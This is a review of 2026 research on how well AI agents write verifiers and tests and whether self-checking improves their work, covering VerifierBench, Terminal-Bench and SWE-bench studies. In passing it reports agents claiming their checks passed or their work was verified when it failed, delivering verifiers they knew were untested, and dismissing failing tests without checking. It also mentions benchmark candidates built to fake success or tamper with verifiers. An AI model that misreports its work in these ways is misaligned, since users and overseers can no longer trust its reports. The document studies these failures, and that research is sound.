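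Stating in advance what to look for can keep an Evaluator from accepting a result that only looks right. For example, a spreadsheet can display correct sales totals without containing the pivot tables the user asked for. One Evaluator program therefore searched the file's contents for the components of a pivot table and found none.

Another program checked two candidate reports on research grants. The task defined a grant as fast-spending if more than 50% of the money was gone after no more than 25% of the grant period, and as slow-spending if less than 25% was gone after at least 75% of the period. The program applied both rules to the source data, found 53 qualifying grants, and confirmed that each report listed exactly those 53.

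Lin and colleagues also isolated the effect of better evaluation by giving different Evaluators the same six attempts at each of 600 office-workflow tasks. The original Evaluator chose a passing attempt on 31.2% of the tasks, and the revised one on 35.8%. In the full system, where the Actor also improved, the chosen attempt passed on 37.0% of the tasks, compared with 34.3% when the Evaluator could read existing records but not make new inspections.

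An Evaluator can still misunderstand an accurate observation. In a task about overdue invoices, one Evaluator mistook the time a file was saved for the date of the report. It then placed all six invoices in the oldest overdue category and replaced a correct report with a wrong one.

### Three tests for the drawer task

The tests below are invented examples that apply these methods to HARBOR's drawer request. They assume that the contract lets a test place the cube and the drawer in the simulation and then call the success condition that the agent wrote.

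| Phrase in the request | Cube | Drawer | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drawer is "largely closed" | Inside | Fully open | No success |
| | Inside | Half open | No success |
| | Inside | Open by 1 cm | Success |
| The cube remains inside | On the table | Closed | No success |
| | Inside, then back on the table | Closed after the cube has left | No success |
| The arm puts the cube into the open drawer | At its starting position, outside the drawer | At its starting position, open by more than 4.5 cm | No success |

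The test of "largely closed" catches the original error because the faulty condition ignores the drawer and passes even when it is fully open. The 1 cm case checks that the condition doesn't require the drawer to be completely shut. The request gives no exact limit, so the test doesn't check positions between 1 cm and half open. If the limit matters, the agent should ask the user.

The test of "remains inside" puts the cube in the drawer, takes it out again and then closes the drawer. A condition that only records whether the cube was ever inside would wrongly report success. The simpler case, in which the cube stays on the table, detects a condition that checks only whether the drawer is closed.

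**The test of "the open drawer"** resets the simulation many times and checks that the cube always starts outside the drawer and that the drawer always starts open far enough for a 4.5 cm cube to fit. It also checks that the success condition is false before the arm has moved, because a robot that does nothing hasn't completed the task.

All three tests can run before the robot's training begins, since they need only the simulation and its success condition. They don't check whether the arm picks up the cube, as the request says, or pushes it across the table until it falls into the drawer, because the final positions could be the same either way. To check this requirement, a test would need a record of the arm's movements. If it has no access to one, the agent should report the requirement as unchecked.

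## How often agent-written tests judge correctly

Most candidates in the Veritas experiments were artificial, so the experiments showed little about whether a verifier accepts a correct solution that its author didn't expect. VerifierBench, which Yin and colleagues presented in October 2026, includes such solutions for every task.

### What VerifierBench measures

An agent in VerifierBench receives the instruction and environment it would get if it were doing the task, plus a description of the verifier's input and output. It doesn't see the reference solution, the official verifier or the candidates the researchers use for scoring. It has 90 minutes to write one verifier and may try out drafts on candidates it makes up, which is called *self-testing*.

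The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks and are of three kinds.

| Kind of task | Tasks | What the verifier judges |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call | 95 | Whether an agent called the right functions with the right arguments |
| Environment-state | 80 | What an agent did in an environment such as a shop's order system, and the state it left behind |
| Code | 47 | A proposed change to real software |

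The researchers run each finished verifier on a hidden set of candidates for its task. There are 4,993 candidates in all:

- 222 reference solutions, one for each task
- 1,344 valid variants, of which 840 change only details such as formatting and 504 use a different implementation or route
- 2,629 ordinary errors, such as unfinished work or one wrong value
- 798 attacks, which exploit a gap in the checks, fake a sign of success or interfere with the verifier.

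Yin and colleagues constructed these candidates to have known labels, so, as with Veritas, the error rates could differ in everyday use.

### The scores

The score is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate, minus 100. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Claude Code, wrote verifiers that accepted 75.8% of correct candidates and rejected 90.4% of wrong ones, so it scored

75.8 + 90.4 − 100 = 66.2

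This was the best result among the 36 combinations of model and harness. Both rates are averages over tasks, so a task with four correct candidates counts as much as one with nine. A perfect set of verifiers scores 100, and a set that never returns a valid verdict scores −100.

Yin and colleagues compared 19 models by running them all in the same harness, Pi. The table shows ten of these models. The scores come from unrounded rates, so some differ by 0.1 from what the table's rounded rates would give.

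| Model in Pi | Correct work accepted (%) | Wrong work rejected (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 94.6 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8 | 96.0 | 52.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.1 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.6 | 85.1 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4 | 83.3 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2 | 87.1 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7 | 82.5 | 14.2 |
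| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1 | 89.5 | 10.6 |

Across all 19 models, the true positive rate ranged from 21.1% to 70.2% and the true negative rate from 79.2% to 96.3%. Every model was better at rejecting wrong work than at accepting correct work. Crashes and missing verifiers explain only part of this difference, because for every model, more than half of the correct candidates that did not pass received an explicit "fail".

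Small differences in the table mean little, because each model wrote only one verifier per task. When GPT-6 Astra wrote a separate batch of verifiers in Pi, it scored 59.0 at low reasoning effort and 59.5 at high effort, about three points below its main result.

Newer models may do better. GPT-5.1 scored 22.2, GPT-5.5 46.6 and GPT-6 Astra 62.1. Kimi K3 scored 18 points higher than Kimi K2.6. But progress was uneven across kinds of task. On environment-state tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 29.1, slightly below GPT-5.6 Terra's 30.0.

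Those tasks were the hardest for most models, as the averages over all 19 show.

| Kind of task | Mean share of correct work accepted (%) | Mean share of wrong work rejected (%) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call | 79.2 | 85.8 | 85.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Code | 40.2 | 90.6 | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Environment-state | 27.7 | 85.2 | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

No model accepted even half of the correct work on environment-state tasks. One likely reason is that a state verifier may have to replay a candidate's actions and work out what state they should produce, while a tool-call verifier can often just compare functions and arguments.

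On tool-call tasks, eight of the 19 models accepted correct work more reliably than they rejected wrong work. False acceptances were also more of a problem there than on environment-state tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's verifiers passed 31.1% of attacks on tool-call tasks but 0.5% on environment-state tasks. A low pass rate for attacks can be misleading, though. GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers stopped every attack on environment-state tasks but rejected 77% of the correct work.

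Veritas's verifiers also erred mainly by rejecting correct work, but other studies more often report weak or missing checks. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles written by language models and found that 38 reported this problem, while 11 reported checks that were too strict. They warn that how often studies report a failure may not match how often it happens. VerifierBench measures both kinds of error directly, on candidates that include many correct alternatives.

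### Verifiers that reject everything

The true positive rate is only 67% mainly because some verifiers reject every candidate solution for their task, right or wrong, rather than because most verifiers reject a few unusual ones. Yin and colleagues examined archived verdicts for nine of the models and found that these verifiers produced 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections.

Unusual solutions fared worse, but not by much. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted 57% of the candidates that used a different implementation or route, 68% of those with cosmetic changes, and 69% of the reference solutions. Nearly a third of its verifiers therefore didn't accept even the reference solution.

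The split is clearer in the separate batch of GPT-6 Astra verifiers. In Pi at low reasoning effort, 123 of the 222 verifiers accepted every correct candidate for their task, 23 accepted some and 76 accepted none. All but one of those 76 also rejected every wrong candidate.

These 75 verifiers lower the average true positive rate and raise the average true negative rate, because each scores 0% on correct work and 100% on wrong work. The averages for the whole batch were 64.0% and 95.0%. Leaving out the 75 verifiers gives these averages for the other 147:

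- true positive rate = (64.0 × 222) ÷ 147 = 97%
- true negative rate = (95.0 × 222 − 100 × 75) ÷ 147 = 92%

This calculation isn't in the paper, but it follows from the published figures. It suggests that the GPT-6 Astra verifiers that accepted anything were usually accurate, though slightly more prone to false acceptance than to false rejection. The 147 tasks may also have been easier to test than the rest, so this accuracy might not carry over.

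An agent could catch a verifier that rejects everything by running it on one correct candidate, but for a new request the agent has to produce that candidate itself.

### A banking verifier with one tool missing

One verifier that failed in this way was for a banking task. A customer wants to close a credit card, and the agent must record the reason and submit an application for another card. The agent's list of allowed tools includes one that looks up the customer's past disputes. This tool only reads information, so it can't change the account.

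GPT-6 Astra, working in Claude Code at low reasoning effort, wrote the verifier. To catch candidates that made unrelated changes to the account, the model had the verifier reject any that used a tool outside an *allowlist*, a list of permitted tools. It left the dispute lookup off this list.

All nine correct candidates in the hidden set used the dispute lookup. The verifier labeled the lookup an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" and rejected all nine without checking whether they had completed the task. In Pi, GPT-6 Astra left the same tool off its list for a similar task and again rejected nine correct candidates.

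The rule against unrelated changes was reasonable, but the allowlist was stricter than the rule. Yin and colleagues call this an *unjustified check*, a condition that isn't required by the instruction, the tool definitions or the environment's rules, and that rejects solutions they permit.

Another unjustified check involved a customer who wanted to remove three office items from an order: a keyboard, headphones and a chair. GPT-6 Astra's verifier identified office items by keywords, which included "headset" but not "headphones". It therefore counted only two, treated the order as the wrong one, and rejected all nine correct candidates.

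The researchers read the code and records of selected GPT-6 Astra verifiers and traced 119 false rejections to unjustified checks in 16 verifiers for 12 tasks. They chose these verifiers to explain failures they already knew about, so the numbers don't measure how common each mistake is. They inferred the causes by reading the code and didn't remove the faulty checks to see whether the verdicts changed.

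### Why self-tests missed the mistakes

The agents could have found these errors by testing their verifiers. In eight of the 16 cases, the self-tests included only solutions that the unjustified check allowed. In the other eight, no correct solution passed a complete self-test, but the agent delivered the verifier anyway.

Yin and colleagues call testing only what the check allows *confirmatory self-testing*. In one example, GPT-6 Astra, working in Pi, wrote a verifier for repairs to a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The verifier rejected any repair that edited a file named `__init__.py`, probably to prevent tampering with the tests. But Django also keeps ordinary source code in files with this name, and the task didn't forbid changing them.

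The agent tested its verifier with a correct repair to `query.py`. The first tests failed because of technical problems, such as a badly formatted repair and an environment that hadn't been reset. After the agent fixed these problems, the verifier accepted the correct repair and rejected the incorrect and empty ones. However, it rejected all four correct candidates in the hidden set, which edited `__init__.py` instead.

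Neither more tests with repairs to `query.py` nor tests with incorrect repairs would have revealed the mistake. A verifier that wrongly objects to edits in a permitted file still returns the right verdict when the repair is incorrect.

In Claude Code, the same model wrote a verifier for this task that protected the test files but let candidates edit ordinary source files. It accepted all four correct candidates. Both verifiers rejected all ten wrong ones, so the other verifier's ban on editing `__init__.py` had not caught any additional wrong candidates. The agent in Claude Code had also tested only repairs to `query.py`, so it succeeded because it wrote a better check rather than because it tested more widely.

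Confirmatory self-testing can also hide a narrower error. In a task about comparing DNA sequences, the tool's definition gave an optional argument the default value "insertion". Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a verifier that treated a missing argument as an empty string instead. Every correct solution in its self-tests included the argument, so they all passed. In the hidden set, the verifier accepted the five correct candidates that included the argument and rejected the four correct candidates that left it out.

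The problem with the banking verifier was that the agent **never saw it pass a correct solution**. The agent wrote a candidate that it believed was correct, although the candidate didn't use the dispute lookup. To judge the candidate, the verifier had to replay its actions in the banking environment, but the agent had already used its 20 allowed runs there. The self-test returned "fail". The agent acknowledged that it hadn't finished checking whether correct work would pass, and then delivered the verifier.

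The replay in that self-test didn't work, and even if it had, the candidate would not have tested the allowlist, because it didn't use the missing tool.

Running a correct solution can also supply information that the verifier needs. In another shopping task, a customer wanted to exchange earbuds. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Claude Code, carried out the exchange in the environment and recorded the resulting state. Its verifier compared candidates with that state and judged all 17 correctly. In Pi, the same model worked out what the exchange should look like but never carried it out successfully. The verifier it wrote there rejected all eight wrong candidates, but also all nine correct ones.

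Whether a self-test runs successfully is not a reliable sign of how well the verifier judges. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote two verifiers for a task about canceling restaurant bookings. Each could read a candidate's function calls as structured data and as the original text. The verifier written in the Codex harness also required the text to be in JSON, a standard data format, although the task didn't say it would be. Its self-tests supplied only the structured data and went as expected, but it rejected all seven correct candidates. In the Pi harness, a technical fault blocked the self-test, but the verifier relied on the structured data and accepted all seven. Both verifiers rejected all 20 wrong candidates.

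Yin and colleagues suggest that agents trace each condition in a verifier to a task requirement, then test the condition with one solution that varies in a way the task permits and another that breaks one requirement. For the drawer task, an agent could check that its verifier accepts success conditions that measure the gap either in centimeters or as a share of the drawer's travel. They also recommend saving some runs for testing the final version and treating a blocked test as inconclusive. They didn't measure whether these steps improve the scores.

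### Reasoning effort and the choice of harness

Giving GPT-6 Astra more time to reason made almost no difference to its total score. Changing from low to high effort raised the score by 0.5 points in Pi and lowered it by 1.3 points in Claude Code. Yin and colleagues did not test this on any other model.

The changes within task types were larger than the totals show. High effort improved scores on code tasks by 3.8 points in Pi and 1.4 in Claude Code, but worsened scores on environment-state tasks by 5.4 points in Pi and 3.6 in Claude Code. On tool-call tasks in Pi, the high-effort verifiers accepted 63 more correct candidates without newly rejecting any correct ones. They also accepted 128 wrong candidates that the low-effort verifiers had rejected, and corrected only three false acceptances.

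At high effort, the agents also used more of their allowance of runs to explore. In Pi, the number of code and environment-state tasks on which they tried to exceed the allowance rose from 4 to 77 out of 127. On 30 of the 32 tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, they ran out of runs before writing the first version of the verifier, compared with none at low effort. They therefore couldn't run the finished verifier in the environment, which may help explain the lower scores on environment-state tasks.

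The choice of harness mattered more. The next table compares Pi with the harness that each model's developer provides.

| Model | Score in Pi | Score in the developer's harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.7 | 50.7 (Gemini CLI) | +15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.0 | 66.2 (Claude Code) | +12.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.1 | 58.0 (Codex) | −4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 5.0 (Gemini CLI) | −9.2 |
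| GPT-5.5 | 46.6 | 30.3 (Codex) | −16.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.9 | 31.0 (Codex) | −21.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.9 | 26.2 (Codex) | −26.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower in Codex than in Pi, mostly because of more false rejections. Its true positive rate fell from 56.8% to 32.3%, while its true negative rate fell by 2.1 points. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on both rates in Claude Code. No harness was best for every model. Claude Code, for example, raised Qwen3.7 Plus's score by 8.7 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 6.5.

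We can't tell from these comparisons which part of a harness made the difference, because the harnesses differ in their instructions, tools and reasoning settings. The surviving Claude Code records for Claude Opus 4.8 show high effort with extended reasoning on, while the older Pi records that list this setting show it off. Some of Opus 4.8's 12-point gain may come from the extra reasoning, although extra reasoning barely changed GPT-6 Astra's totals.

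### Comparison with tests that people wrote

VerifierBench can't show whether people write better verifiers than agents do, because it treats the verdicts of the benchmarks' official verifiers as correct. But Yin and colleagues first audited those verifiers and found how often they were defective.

The audit started with 267 tasks. The researchers ran each official verifier on every candidate, investigated any verdict that differed from the intended one, and repeated the runs to see whether the verdicts changed. They also confirmed that the candidates could expose a verifier that always passes, one that always fails, and one that accepts only the reference solution. Finally, they planted faults in the official verifiers and required the candidates to reveal every fault.

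They excluded 45 tasks (17%) because of defects in the original benchmarks. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, counted skipped tests as passed. Another Terminal-Bench verifier treated a browser's failure to start as evidence that a web page had shown no alert. Three verifiers for code tasks could give full marks when the test report was empty. Five tool-call tasks had answer keys that conflicted with the rules for default arguments, which Qwen3.7 Plus also got wrong in the DNA task.

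The 17% figure depends heavily on the shared bug. Outside Terminal-Bench, the researchers excluded 8 of 230 tasks, or 3.5%. Neither percentage is comparable with the agents' error rates, because the audit counts a verifier as defective even if it judges most candidates correctly.

At least 39 of the 45 defects could let wrong work pass, the opposite of the agents' usual error. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency when they audited the official verifiers of six benchmarks for Veritas. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the official solution with one part removed. In another benchmark, the verifier for a data-processing task never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so a candidate could assign every transaction to "unknown customer" and still get full marks.

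Human-written tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. In 35.5% of these problems, the tests required details of the solution that the task description didn't specify. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the description. One task was to make a diagram tool show type information, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used a different one would fail.

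OpenAI chose those 138 problems because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so they were more likely than average to have faulty tests. Even if the other 362 problems had no faults, the two kinds of overly strict test would affect about 75 of the 500 problems, or 15%. These faults remained after three experts had reviewed each problem for the original benchmark.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimated that about 30% of them are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers named letting incomplete solutions pass as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

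*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares a human expert and an AI agent on a related job. Each designed a single judge, based on instructions to a language model, for evaluating agents that operate a computer. The AI agent reached about 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time. When it started from the expert's best version, it still found improvements that didn't increase false acceptances. This result is only a rough guide to how people and agents would compare on VerifierBench, because a judge that serves many tasks is different from a program written for one request.

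## Whether writing tests helps agents finish tasks

VerifierBench measured whether agents' tests return the right verdict, which is a separate question from whether writing a test improves an agent's work. In the drawer task, a test that correctly rejects the faulty success condition helps only if the agent then repairs the condition. If the agent misreads the result or runs out of steps, the user still gets the wrong simulation. A poor test can also help, for example if a false alarm leads the agent to recheck its code and find a real mistake.

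### What agents do after a first complete attempt

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied both questions in the same runs. Ten models each attempted the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times, all in the same simple harness. Its instructions don't tell the model to check its work. The researchers analyzed each run in four steps:

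1. Three language models read the record of the run, without its official score, and mark the tool call after which the agent first had a complete candidate. A partial draft doesn't count, but a full solution with a mistake does.
2. The same models note whether the agent then checked this candidate, and whether the first round of checks showed an error, no error or nothing usable.
3. The researchers repeat the agent's commands in a fresh environment up to the marked call, and run the official test on the result.
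4. They compare this verdict with the agent's own check and with the official verdict on the final work.

The replay worked in 98% of cases. The labels are less certain, because the three models were right 77% to 87% of the time on 20 runs whose labels people had corrected.

In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof in the proof checker Coq that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers. It filled both gaps and ran the compiler, which rejected one step. The agent changed that step, compiled the proof without errors and finished. The first version fails the official test, and the second passes.

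Most runs went less smoothly, as the averages over the ten agents show.

| Measure | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a complete candidate in which the agent checked it | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Wrong candidates in which the check showed an error | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Correct candidates for which the check showed no error | 90.25% | 87–93% |
| Error signals that were right | 92.65% | 85–99% |
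| Clean results that were right | 51.52% | 30–67% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired by the end | 49.36% | 24–76% |

An error counts as detected if it appears in the check's output, even if the agent overlooks it. Some of the errors counted as failed repairs may therefore be ones the agent never noticed.

Weaker models had more trouble repairing their errors, while stronger models had more trouble exposing them. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, wrote checks that exposed 70% of its wrong candidates, but it repaired only 24% of the errors they exposed. GPT-5.5's checks exposed only 50%, but it repaired 75% of those. One likely reason is that a stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain are harder to expose.

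Across the ten models, repair success and final accuracy have a correlation of 0.98. This doesn't prove that better repair alone would raise accuracy, because a model that is better at the tasks will probably do better on both measures.

On average, 31.93% of first candidates and 57.34% of final answers were correct. This gain of 25.4 percentage points covers everything the agents did after the first candidate, including improvements they might have made without a test. Some first candidates were also rough drafts that the agent always meant to revise. Because nearly every agent checked its work, the study has no group of unchecked runs for comparison.

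The published rates suggest that, on average, about 18.5 points of the gain followed from a detected error. This estimate isn't in the paper. It comes from multiplying each model's share of wrong candidates by its detection and repair rates. The remaining 7 points or so must come mostly from other runs, such as those in which the first check found nothing but the agent kept working. Even for the 18.5 points, the check only signaled an error, and the agent still had to find the cause and fix it.

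### How much a clean result is worth

A clean result that is right only 51.52% of the time sounds no better than a coin toss. But only about 32% of the candidates were correct to begin with, so a clean result did raise the chance that a candidate was correct. Bayes' rule shows how the two figures are related:

P(correct | clean) = p × c ÷ [p × c + (1 − p) × m]

Here p is the share of first candidates that are correct, c is the share of correct candidates that get a clean result, and m is the share of wrong candidates that get a clean result. The study's averages give c = 0.9025 and m = 1 − 0.6143 = 0.3857, if we count the very few checks with no usable result as clean.

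Suppose agents produce 1,000 first candidates, of which 319 are correct. About 288 of the correct candidates and 263 of the 681 wrong ones get a clean result, so 52% of the 551 candidates with clean results are correct. If 800 of the 1,000 are correct, about 722 correct candidates and 77 wrong ones get a clean result, and the figure rises to 90%. The test catches the same share of wrong candidates in both cases, but the figure is higher in the second because fewer candidates are wrong to begin with.

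The next table repeats the calculation for other values of p and adds the reliability of an error signal, assuming that 9.75% of correct candidates cause a false alarm.

| Correct first candidates | Clean results that are right | Error signals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 98% |
| 32% | 52% | 93% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 80% | 90% | 61% |

The table is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it assumes that tests expose the same share of errors however good the first attempts are. The study suggests otherwise. GPT-5.5's first candidates were correct 49% of the time. At the average rates, about 69% of its clean results should have been correct, but the study measured 64%, because its checks exposed fewer errors than average.

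Passing its own tests can also be much weaker evidence than this that an agent's work is correct. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build software features in stages and used hidden tests to judge the new behavior at each stage. In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last run of its own tests passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When that last run failed, 45.2% of stages still passed the hidden tests.

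The timing of the check may explain part of the difference. Luo and colleagues looked at the first check, while Wang and colleagues looked at the last one. By then an agent has usually fixed the errors its tests can detect, so most of the remaining errors are ones its tests miss.

Agents also tended to dismiss failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or older than its changes. It confirmed this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those stages.

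### Prompting agents to write more tests, or fewer

To measure what tests contribute, researchers need to vary how often agents write them while keeping the tasks the same. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind CodeT, did this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They first examined 3,000 published runs by six models in a simple harness that advises agents to test edge cases but leaves the details to the model.

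| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and solved nearly as many tasks as the best model. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that tests are useless. Comparing solved with unsolved tasks has a similar problem. Agents that wrote test files ran them 6.45 times per unsolved task and 4.82 times per solved one, probably because they kept trying longer on hard tasks.

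Many of the files were not tests in the strict sense. An *assertion* fails if a condition is false, while a print statement only displays a value. In tasks where it wrote test files, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about five assertions and 20 value-displaying print statements. The other models with enough files to analyze also wrote more prints than assertions. The file doesn't specify what a printed value should be, so the agent has to decide whether it is right.

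Chen and colleagues then ran four of the models again with changed instructions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were told to write at least one new test file per task, and the other two were told not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks on which the agent changed its behavior as asked | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
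| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed at 359, but it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Each model ran only once under each instruction, so these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

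The results do not rule out that agents solve fewer tasks when they write no tests. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from a drop of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it failed 49 that it had solved before and solved 28 that it had failed before. On the other 127 tasks, however, it had a net gain of 12. The two groups are hard to compare because the model's behavior determined which tasks fell into each.

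The instructions also applied only to new test files, so an agent could still run the project's existing tests or try a line of code at the command line. The experiment therefore measures what new test files add to other kinds of checking, and it detected little added benefit for these models and tasks. Without new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking used half as many input tokens.

### Counterexamples returned during the run

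Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, tried a more elaborate kind of checking. While the agent works, it submits claims, such as an intermediate result in a calculation. Separate sessions of a language model then check each claim:

- One session lists the conditions that must hold for the claim to be true. For the final claim, it sees only the task and a description of the starting state, so the agent can't shrink the goal to "the provided tests pass".
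- A critic tries to describe a case that meets every condition although the claim is false, or a correct solution that a condition would reject.
- Three more sessions propose a way to check each condition, run the check and review the evidence.

An ordinary program combines the check results into a verdict. A crashed or missing check never counts in the agent's favor, and the program rejects a claim only on conclusive evidence. If a check refutes a claim, the agent receives the counterexample with its next call. A certificate records the verdict and its evidence. On two of the three benchmarks in the experiment, an agent that tried to stop without a certificate had to keep working, up to three times per final claim.

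The experiment compared the same agent with and without this verifier. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. In CyberGym, the agent must find an input that crashes a vulnerable program but not the repaired version.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the plain agent | Solved with the verifier | Solved only with the verifier | Solved only by the plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
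| FrontierMath | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

Tasks with the same outcome in both runs don't help show which run is better, so the strength of the evidence depends on the last two columns. If the verifier made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 0 would occur 25% of the time. Splits at least as uneven as those for Terminal-Bench and CyberGym would occur about 5% and about 6% of the time. The three benchmarks together split 30 to 9, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time.

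GPT-5.6 Luna did both the work and the checking, so the gain didn't come from a stronger model. It may have come partly from extra effort. The runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, and the plain agent wasn't given that extra time or told to keep working. Sun and colleagues list a comparison with equal computing effort as future work.

On one FrontierMath problem, a good counterexample helped an agent correct an error too small for an ordinary numerical check to detect. The plain agent's answer and the second agent's first answer were the same wrong number, which differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵. The verifier refuted that answer by mathematical analysis, and the second agent then corrected it.

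In a separate experiment on finished Terminal-Bench work, the verifier found an error that the official tests had missed. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue λ of a small matrix A and its eigenvector v, which must satisfy Av = λv. The official correctness tests used one random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one that made the program fail. Its entries were as far apart as 0.5 and 5 × 10²³, and rounding errors made the program return a vector that didn't satisfy the equation. An agent that receives such a matrix can reproduce the fault, which it couldn't do if it were told only that the program had failed.

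The verifier also made mistakes. It rejected a correct video-processing program for importing `sys`, a standard Python module that was not among the three libraries the task named.

### Why the findings differ

The type of task explains some of the disagreement between these studies. On Terminal-Bench, about two thirds of the first candidate solutions were wrong, and running a command often exposed the fault, as the compiler did with the proof. In SWE-bench Verified, the projects already have tests, and the models solved 60% to 74% of the tasks under the original instructions, so a new test file could help less.

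An agent's tests are weaker still when it can't run the real system. In *GameSWE* (2026), agents changed the code of computer games without access to the running game. They checked their work with syntax checks, text searches and stand-ins for the game built on the agents' own assumptions. Of 617 failed attempts, 427 failed only after the code was in the game. In at least 191 of the 617, the agent said in its final message that its checks had passed or that it had verified the work.

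**The strength of the feedback** matters too. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 software requests, each building on the agent's own earlier code. Without feedback, the agents completed 51% of the chains on average. In a second version, hidden tests from the projects' developers checked the agent's work on each request. If the work failed, the agent was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair it. Average completion rose to 59%.

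More informative messages worked better. In a follow-up test of two models, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as rejecting its work three times without saying why. A few false alarms did little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected one in ten correct submissions, completion fell by at most two percentage points. But even when a rejection was correct, repairs sometimes broke working code, and the share of chains in which this happened rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

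Telling agents to test without telling them what to test can make their work worse. In *TDAD* (2026), agents given a test-first procedure broke more existing tests than agents without one, 9.94% compared with 6.08%. When a tool showed the agents which existing tests their changes might affect, the figure fell to 1.82%.

Two other systems used tests to help the agent understand the problem. In *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026), agents that had to reason about inputs and expected outputs before writing tests solved 68% of the issues, compared with 61% without this step. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) guides agents with a diagnosis based on tests that reproduce the bug, and removing either of its two stages lowered the share of solved issues by 8 to 10 percentage points.

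**Who did the checking** made a large difference in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026). Agents had to build 20 web applications, and people had written the tests. A language model tried each test in a browser and reported failures to the builder. The table shows the average share of tests that the finished applications passed, counting partial passes as half. The ranges cover three ways of organizing the repairs.

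| Builder | Tester | Without the repair loop | With the repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | 83.2–91.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | 70.6–79.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 81.8–84.4% |

As a tester, Qwen3.5 often reported its own mistakes as application failures, such as when it used a faulty command to click a button it had found on the page. In one case, the same mistake used up all five rounds of repair. Results improved when Sonnet replaced Qwen3.5 as the tester, with the builder unchanged.

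These gains are probably larger than an agent would get from tests it wrote itself. Liang and colleagues used the same human-written requirements in the repair loop and in the final evaluation, so the builder was fixing the exact failures it would be evaluated on.

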